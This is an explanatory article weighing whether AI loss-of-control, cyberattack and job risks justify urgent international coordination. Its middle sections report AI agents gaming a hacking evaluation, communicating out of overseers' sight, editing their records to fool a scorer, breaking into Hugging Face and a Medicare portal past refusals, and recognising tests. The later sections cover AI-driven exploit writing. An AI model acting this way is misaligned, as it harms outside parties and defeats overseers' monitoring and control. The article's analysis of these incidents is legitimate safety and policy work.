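# Do AI loss of control, job losses and cyberattacks justify urgent international coordination now?

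## What is the dispute about?

In 2026 scientists, the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies and United Nations officials asked governments to act together soon on AI. They feared that people could lose control of AI systems, and that AI would make cyberattacks worse and put many people out of work. The United States government answered that each country should build its own capacity to manage AI. According to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), other critics suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would entrench their dominance, or feared that badly designed rules would slow useful applications and drive research elsewhere.

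### Basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools and often the internet. A chatbot can answer a question about trains to Lyon, but an agent asked to arrange the trip compares fares, books and pays for a seat, and writes to the hotel.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT, and the same one can power a chatbot or an agent. The model behind a company's most expensive chatbot subscription is usually a frontier model. American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading models. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Some models are open-weight,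 which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters and the maker cannot recall them.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users intended. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of open customer complaints might close them all unread. Greater capability makes ordinary mistakes, such as sending a refund to the wrong customer, less frequent, but it can make misalignment worse because the agent gets better at reaching the wrong goal. The UN's scientific panel on AI drew this distinction in a passage that appears in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

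That panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. It also supplied the definition of loss of control that most of the debate now uses. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the complaints example, the manager orders the agent to stop, but it carries on from a copy on a server she cannot reach. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, thinks people could lose control of an AI system if three conditions held at once: its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to achieve that goal, and its environment does not prevent it from doing so.

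The definition sets no minimum size, so a loss of control could last an afternoon and do little damage, or it could be worldwide and permanent. People who publicly warn of it usually mean something close to the worldwide, permanent kind. Whether small cases will grow into severe ones is an open question. The panel's page presenting its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen.

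The word "agent" is itself disputed. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, published in Social Europe, argues that these systems have no real agency because they cannot form goals of their own, and that responsibility therefore stays with the people who set their tasks. The panel holds that in the best-known case of 2026, a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the systems pursued a goal that their developers had not assigned. In both accounts, no person directed the individual steps. They differ on whether the problem lies in how a company sets up tasks or in how the whole industry trains its models. An industry-wide training problem would be harder to leave to one company.

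### How three concerns became one argument

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a survey of the evidence, treated the three concerns under separate headings: cyberattacks as malicious use, loss of control as a malfunction, and effects on the labour market as a systemic risk. Their causes differ. Most cyberattacks involve a person with bad intentions, loss of control begins with a system that goes wrong, and job losses can happen even when a system works as its buyers hoped.

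AI agents brought the concerns together. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the UN panel's preliminary report in July forecast that agents would soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, and raised questions about labour markets, cybersecurity and control together. An agent that can do a programmer's work for a week can replace some of that work or look for a way into someone's network, and it works with little supervision during that week. Bengio led the February survey and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected bodies would be, although dozens of other experts worked on each.

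Events then moved quickly:

- 1 July: The UN panel published its preliminary report, and Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait, as The National reported.
- 16 July: Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported a break-in, and within days it emerged that OpenAI's own agents had carried it out during a test, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*.
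- 12 September: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models in an essay that Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises.
- 14 September: Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked states and companies to act urgently, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).
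- 21 September: The UN panel published its brief on the break-in.
- 23 September: The UN Security Council heard Bengio and three company heads, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).
- 24 September: President Donald Trump received China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington for talks that included AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

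The three concerns are less closely connected than the public argument suggests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listed them all in one sentence: losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Eleven days later, the warnings given to the Security Council largely left out jobs. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the major threats, and Amodei named misuse and loss of control, in Xinhua's account. This is partly because the Council deals with peace and security. Amodei told its members that these two dangers were too grave to leave to ministries of the economy or of information technology alone, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*.

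### What "coordination" can mean

International coordination is any joint action by states on AI. It runs from very light commitments to very heavy ones.

| Form, from weakest to strongest | What states would do | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Support a common assessment of the evidence | Some money and experts' time |
| Incident notification | Tell one another about serious AI failures and attacks | Some secrecy |
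| Common testing standards | Measure the abilities and risks of models in the same way | The freedom to set their own tests |
| Agreed prohibitions | Ban certain uses, such as developing biological weapons with AI | The banned uses |
| Binding limits on development | License, slow or stop work on the most capable models | Possibly an economic or military lead |

This order is approximate. Amodei suggested that every country could support a narrow ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, whereas a testing standard that governments take seriously may require outsiders to examine a company's most valuable product. Limits on development depend heavily on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, but verification matters little for shared science.

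The United States government favored a weak form of international coordination. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council to concentrate on sharing best practices and not pursue a global regulatory scheme, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI the day before. His government had also been discussing with China a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to be a national security matter, according to The Straits Times's *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. These positions are consistent, because a government can want to communicate with a rival about incidents without accepting international regulation.

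尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported from the same meeting that Russia agreed people must control AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls, while France urged states to write joint rules within the UN. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, a request broad enough to fit several rows of the table.

The company heads mostly asked for measures in the middle of the scale. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and fast reporting of incidents. Amodei added systems that would let states verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested compulsory sharing of full agent traces, the records of what an agent did at each step. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI, so that a few companies or countries would not hold all the power. Wider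 open-source use is hard to reconcile with strict limits on development, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Bengio went further and called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Two days later, a coalition of scientists, lawmakers and civil society groups called for independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms (El Cronista, *UN*). Amodei's call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, is also near this end of the debate, although he says it does not mean halting model training. The first of his three steps, placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, requires no involvement from foreign governments. Only the third involves coordination between democratic and authoritarian states.

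How many countries join an agreement is separate from how strongly it binds them, since two countries could accept strict commitments even if all 193 UN members agreed on very little. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes work on three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow arrangement between the United States and China, and UN processes that include all member states.

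People also use "urgent" to mean different things. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers were imminent, a stronger claim than the panel he co-chairs was willing to make in its brief. Guterres argued in July that governments and their citizens lose influence over where AI leads for as long as there are no common rules. His argument depends only on the belief that rules become harder to make as time passes, not on when a disaster might happen.

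### Five premises

The claim that AI justifies urgent international coordination rests on five premises:

1. The harm is serious.
2. It is near, or preventing it takes long preparation.
3. National action alone cannot handle it.
4. A workable joint remedy exists.
5. Acting now beats waiting.

Each can be true or false independently of the others, and if any one is false for a given concern, the claim fails for that concern.

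How serious a risk is depends on how large the harm would be and how likely it is. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He bases his case on what a more capable swarm could do if it were just as misaligned. A critic can accept the facts about the break-in and still expect better safeguards to be in place before such a swarm exists.

The second premise has two halves because a distant harm can still require early work. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and put into force, states that expect trouble in five years need to start now. But a government that can fix a problem within a month has time to learn more before acting, even if it expects the harm next year.

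Showing that a harm crosses borders is not enough to establish the third premise. The usual argument is that one country's choices impose harm on others that it has little reason to take into account, which economists call an externality. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds a second argument, that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Even a state that handles its own failures well would therefore learn from other states' reports.

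National law may also change what companies do abroad, however. Nick Moës, head of the policy organisation The Future Society, said at the coalition's September conference that rules in California and the European Union already push multinational companies to change their models worldwide. According to the account in El Cronista, training a frontier model costs so much that a company will build one version to the strictest standard. If so, one large market's rules can achieve part of what a treaty would, at least for companies that want to sell there. They have much less effect on a government's own secret project.

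Even supporters are cautious about the fourth premise. Amodei wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and he treats checking compliance as a serious difficulty. If states cannot agree on a remedy or check compliance with it, the argument does not show that urgent coordination is justified, however grave the danger.

The last premise depends on how to resolve what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed. The choice is harder when a measure is difficult to reverse. A government can easily stop exchanging incident reports if the fear proves unfounded, but it would find it much harder to undo a licensing authority that employs staff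 and that companies have adapted to. Stronger forms of coordination therefore need stronger support from all five premises.

A person may therefore accept the claim for one concern and reject it for another. For cyberattacks, the first premise rests partly on present evidence, since Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses in which criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools. Someone may accept that evidence but doubt the fourth premise, because states that attack one another's networks make poor partners in defending them. Severe loss of control has not happened, so the case for that concern depends more on the second and fifth premises, where people disagree about the future and about how much risk to accept.

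The third premise is weakest for jobs, because national governments run most of the obvious remedies, such as taxes, training and unemployment benefits. Someone could believe that job losses will be the largest of the three harms and still see no use for a treaty about them. The Social Europe contributor disputes the first premise, arguing that AI now affects practically every occupation but replaces the operational part of the work, so workers exposed to AI are not necessarily displaced by it.

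Poorer countries can have different priorities. Most African states use frontier models built elsewhere and may bear a disproportionate share of the labour disruption, according to the Mail & Guardian article. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, warned in a UN release that AI can displace workers and widen inequality where skills and institutions are missing. A finance minister in such a country could reasonably want international help with jobs first, while an official in Washington might exchange incident reports with Beijing and regard employment as a matter for Congress.

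## How strong is the evidence that people could lose control of AI systems?

Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence that AI agents might escape human control came from laboratory experiments, many of which researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face added a case from outside the laboratory, with a real victim. The main facts are now fairly well established, but people still disagree about what caused the break-in. They also disagree about how much evidence a small loss of control that ended within days provides about a worldwide and permanent one.

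### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, which helps the company decide what safeguards a model needs. It used 898 test tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with one specified weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Many had no proper solution. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that nobody can break into 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs through the intended weakness. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to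 keep AI systems under control.

The trouble had begun in May, during training, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started leaving messages for one another on a shared internal system. Before the end of the month, some had reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed, but the managers who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

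On 8 July an AI agent stuck on an impossible task started a new message board. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They got past OpenAI's and Hugging Face's safeguards by finding and combining security weaknesses. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

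The agents were trying to cheat on the test, as investigators could see in the agents' chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it acts). Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their records and reject flags obtained by cheating. They went to Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags on the first day and passed without the attack.

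Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, partly with its own AI tools, and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents had run code on dozens of the company's servers and taken full control of one. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

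OpenAI did not knowingly end the attack, which was over before the company noticed anything. Most of the agents, including the ones coordinating the others, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. It linked them to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July it said publicly that its agents were responsible.

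Both detailed accounts depend on OpenAI to some degree, and OpenAI wrote one of them. For the other, it asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, and it could remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and spent six days on the company's premises. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They found no case of the model lying to them but could not rule it out.

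The message logs and Hugging Face's disclosure support the basic story well, but claims about how training produced the behaviour depend almost entirely on OpenAI's statements.

### Other cases

Other cases soon came to light. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that an earlier swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the agents made roughly 17,000 edits in May and June, using the site to share answers and ways around their restrictions. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

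A case in Australia is in some ways more telling than the one at Hugging Face, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine and visited a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. When the portal refused it some information, the agent found a way around the refusal and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's review found that the material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. The incident may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*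 (2026).

OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the breach until 10 September. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was not very sophisticated and agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had obtained data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

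That number shows that the July attack was not a one-off, but without a total to compare it with, it does not show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI found the incidents by using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of its records, and a longer search would probably find more. Anthropic did give a total. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, which it blamed on an outside evaluator's faulty set-up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of its own hacking evaluation, or about 8 per cent. 80,000 Hours lists both results. The rates are enormously different, probably largely because the tasks differed and so did what each organisation counted.

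AI systems also misbehave in everyday use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The harm was trivial, but much as in the larger cases, the assistant achieved what its user wanted in a way the user had not approved.

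### The UN panel's brief

The UN's scientific panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so its brief interprets known facts and is not additional evidence for them.

The panel found all three of Bengio's conditions for loss of control in the July attack. The agents had a goal that no developer had assigned, which was to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence. They were capable enough to find new security flaws and divide the work among hundreds of agents. Their environment allowed the attack because several layers of protection failed together. The panel's list of these failures, quoted in Common Dreams, covers network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

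However, each condition can hold to a different degree. The agents' goal was narrow, and their environment became much less permissive once Hugging Face noticed them. All three conditions can hold in an incident that causes little damage, so their presence in July does not show that a catastrophe is near.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents today. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. In its July report, the panel had already told governments that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to Rudaw.

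### Poor security or a problem with training?

The panel's default explanation of the incident is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. Its second explanation, which it considers more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

There is plenty of evidence for the security explanation. OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it uses for its customers. It had software that scans models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that models' measured inclination to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the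 instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the research group of the security company Recorded Future, takes a similar view and warns that inflated claims can obscure how AI is changing security threats.

A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs many agents. If one agent in ten would attack outside systems under test conditions, the reduction would bring that to one in a thousand, or about 30 in a run of 30,000. The July agents also recruited one another. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files, more than 90 per cent of the agents then active on the message board joined the attack.

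The evidence for the training explanation comes mainly from OpenAI, whose researchers reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. They found that complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden evaluation files, became more common as training went on, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. Severe cases of forbidden communication between agents also increased. OpenAI thinks these began when agents that had learned to work in teams did so where they should not have.

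Many agents also recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7 per cent did alter them in small trials. In every case the investigators saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and none gave deceiving people as its reason.

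The two explanations are compatible, and OpenAI accepts both. Poor security explains why the agents could get out, and training helps explain why so many tried. The Medicare case also suggests that security alone is not a full explanation, because that agent was doing ordinary research and met an explicit barrier. But the phrase "goals of their own" may overstate what the records show. The agents pursued a passing score, which is close to what their training had rewarded. They went far beyond what anyone had permitted to get it, but there is little sign that they had any goal unrelated to the test.

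OpenAI could test how much each cause contributes by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether training rewarded cheating, then putting both in the same poorly protected environment. If only the version rewarded for cheating tried to break out, that would strongly suggest that training was responsible. Outsiders cannot run this experiment, and OpenAI told the investigators that the research model was unavailable even to its own staff.

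Counting attempts as well as successes would also help. Better isolation will reduce successful break-outs whichever explanation is right, so a year without incidents would not show that attempts had stopped. If attempts stayed common in well-protected systems and across companies that train their models differently, the industry would have a training problem. If they nearly disappeared once agents had clear instructions and a way to report that a task was impossible, the security explanation would look much stronger.

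### The shelved model

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

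This suggests that better isolation alone had not solved the problem, since OpenAI had been tightening both its security and its training since July. The testing did work, because the company caught the fault before release and gave up a planned launch. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Either OpenAI had reduced the problem enough to meet the standards it sets for its own products, or the new model never had it to the same degree. Outsiders would need the failure rates of both models to judge.

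### What experiments can and cannot show

OpenAI identified four patterns of misconduct behind the July attack, one of which was that agents adopted goals from one another. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents together achieved results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore miss behaviour that appears only when many of them work together. But the attack is not enough to determine how much contact with other agents changed their behaviour, because the agents that found the message board were usually already stuck on impossible tasks and looking for ways to cheat.

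Controlled tests can isolate causes because a researcher can change one condition, run the same agents again and count what happens, which nobody can do with a real incident. A single bad result can also prove that a behaviour is possible, but tests are much worse at showing how often it will happen among ordinary users. Developers often remove safeguards for a test, and they may set tasks that are unusually hard or even impossible, as in July. Both choices can make agents look more dangerous than the products people use.

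Other features of testing can make agents look safer than they are. Bengio and colleagues noted in February that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The July agents spent days reasoning about how a scorer would judge them, so this concern is not just theoretical.

A model with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still get through 10,000 test runs without a failure about 5 per cent of the time, so a clean record over that many runs cannot confidently rule out any lower rate. If users gave the model a million similar tasks a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300 failures a day. This calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Clean tests alone can never give enough reassurance about a failure that would be disastrous even if it happened only once.

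The Hugging Face incident began in a test with weakened safeguards, but the agents attacked real servers. One academic quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) said it was a much more concrete example of alignment failure than earlier ones, which had appeared in controlled settings. The incident is good evidence that agents can attack real servers, but a poor basis for estimating how often the agents that companies sell to the public would do so.

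### Expert judgement

Nobody has observed a severe loss of control, so much of the public argument relies on what experts expect. The February *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues recorded that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to need serious attention now. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a severe loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

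Some people have put numbers on their expectations. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Forecasting Existential Risks* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament, run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, whose participants included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Two well-known estimates come from people who have worked at AI companies. Dario Amodei gave his at an Axios conference in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, gave his to The New York Times in 2024.

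| Who | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, because people cannot control AI | 10% (median) |
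| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | 70% |

These numbers are not all estimates of the same event. Amodei's 25 per cent could include misuse by people or economic collapse, so it is not an estimate of loss of control. The researchers' answers are also inconsistent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the probability of those outcomes from loss of control cannot exceed their probability from all AI causes. Yet the researchers who were asked only about loss of control gave the higher median. Many of them probably gave rough impressions rather than calculated estimates.

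Insiders are worth listening to because they see unreleased models and internal test results. In May 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet, about two months before the company disclosed any of it. Resignations can add some weight to insiders' warnings, because people who leave may give up valuable shares and a powerful position. But a resignation is often better evidence about a company than about the technology. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024 and complained that safety had come second to new products. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril, not only from AI but also from biological weapons and other connected crises.

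There are also reasons to discount what insiders say. People who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so a high average risk estimate among them partly reflects who took the job. A company's warning about its own product can also advertise the product's power or support rules that would protect the company's position. But companies also have a reason to understate the danger, since admitting that their models are dangerous may lose them customers or lead to lawsuits. It is therefore unclear whether to adjust an insider's estimate up or down to correct for bias. Advocates may be biased too. 80,000 Hours believes that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, but it has held a version of that view for a decade and was likely to see new incidents as confirmation.

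The superforecasters have less at stake, but their record on AI is poor. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI did reach that standard by 2025, so both groups underestimated its progress. This weakens any low estimate of the risk that AI will destroy humanity if the estimate depends on slow progress, but it does not prove the estimate wrong.

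These judgements show that many informed people consider a catastrophe possible, but they do not support any particular estimate. Nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented event against past cases, and the estimates in the table differ by a factor of more than 180.

### From small losses of control to a severe one

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades cases by how severe the harm is and how long it persists, from minor deviations up to a strict loss of control that is both catastrophic and permanent. The July incident is near the bottom of that scale. It meets the UN panel's definition in a limited sense, because OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents for several weeks. But this was because OpenAI did not know that the attack was happening, not because it tried to stop the attack and failed. Better monitoring could have detected it.

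Several more things would have to happen before a case like this became severe and irreversible. The agents would need a goal that lasted beyond a single task and gave them a reason to avoid being stopped. In July, their goal was tied to a test. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents just noted that their credentials no longer worked, or waited. The UN panel found that some systems have resisted shutdown, so a different reaction is possible, but resisting in an experiment is far easier than holding out against a company that controls the computers.

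Agents would also have to survive outside their developer's reach. They would need a copy of the model, enough computing power to run it, and a way to replace any machines that people took away. OpenAI describes stolen credentials and data, but no copy of the model running beyond its control. However, Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the swarm passed its efforts on to two later generations of agents, which operated undetected for weeks. Those agents were still running on OpenAI's own machines, where the company could switch them off once it knew about them.

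Finally, defenders everywhere would have to fail to recover. There is no direct evidence for this step, and informed people disagree about it most. Those who expect a catastrophe point out that agents are improving quickly, and that every safeguard failed in the July attack against a model that newer ones have already surpassed. Sceptics reply that defenders will have the same improved AI, and that OpenAI could easily have strengthened the protections that failed in July.

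The evidence is therefore strong that current agents sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, and that they can harm outsiders when they do. The evidence that ordinary training contributes to this is moderate, since the best records belong to one company. The risk of a severe and irreversible loss of control is only inferred, and the inference depends on how fast agents improve compared with the people and systems monitoring them. Oversight was slow in July, when OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had run code on another company's servers.

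## How much has AI changed cyberattacks?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, but most cyberattacks are the work of people who want money or secrets. AI changes how much skill and time they need. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI had made software flaws much quicker to find and, in some cases, quicker to exploit. There was much less evidence about how much it had increased the damage from attacks.

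### What AI makes cheaper

An attacker usually breaks into a computer system by exploiting a flaw in its software or by tricking someone into giving up a password. A flaw is of little use until someone works out a reliable way to take advantage of it, called an exploit.

AI has most visibly changed the search for software flaws. The developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on roughly 70 per cent of websites, suspected a weakness in 2024, but nobody could show how an attack would work. Two years later researchers using OpenAI's models found a way, according to ITWeb's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*. Wiz, one of the security companies involved, said the work would have been difficult to do by hand and even harder at scale, Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk* reports. Human expertise still mattered, because a person had decided where to look, starting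 from a similar bug dating back to 2004, according to a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

AI can also write exploits. Programmers often publish a fix in a program's public code before users receive the update, and anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases. Each cost about $1,000, which a small-time criminal could afford.

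AI can help attackers deceive people by writing a fluent, personal message to each of thousands of targets in their own language. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail, but limited systematic data on how common or severe they are.

Defenders can use the same skills to search their own code. AI tools helped PHP's developers check reports of flaws and reproduce the attacks, while people judged the reports and chose the fixes, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026). AI helps less once a flaw is confirmed, when developers have to agree on a patch (the corrected code), make sure it does not break other programs, and persuade millions of owners to install it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) that AI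 is worse at creating patches than at exploiting bugs.

### The Claude campaign and the Mythos alarm

In September 2025 Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its model Claude to try to infiltrate technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) quotes a description of the campaign as possibly the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the group had attacked about 30 targets and breached a few. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but said the model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

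Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders have had little chance to check its account. If it is right, the group gained speed and labour more than new abilities, since a state's hackers could have attacked the same organisations without AI by using more people or taking more time. These gains may matter more for groups that could never have hired those people.

The next alarm came before any known attack. Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, held an urgent meeting about it with the heads of banks. Powell had worried since at least 2021 that an attack could stop financial institutions from tracking payments and set off a market collapse. The meeting is evidence of how seriously officials took the model,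 but not of harm. By the autumn, researchers investigating the PHP flaws were using Mythos for defence, as one of several AI tools.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two critical flaws in PHP, which the press called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a web server, or read its memory, without logging in. The security company Calif reported a working attack to PHP's developers on 11 August, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. The developers planned to publish patches on 22 October, but details leaked about two days early and they moved the release forward to 21 October. Even so, Calif published a video of the attack by mistake and another company shipped corrected software too soon, so attackers could study the fix before most users could install it, according to @IT.

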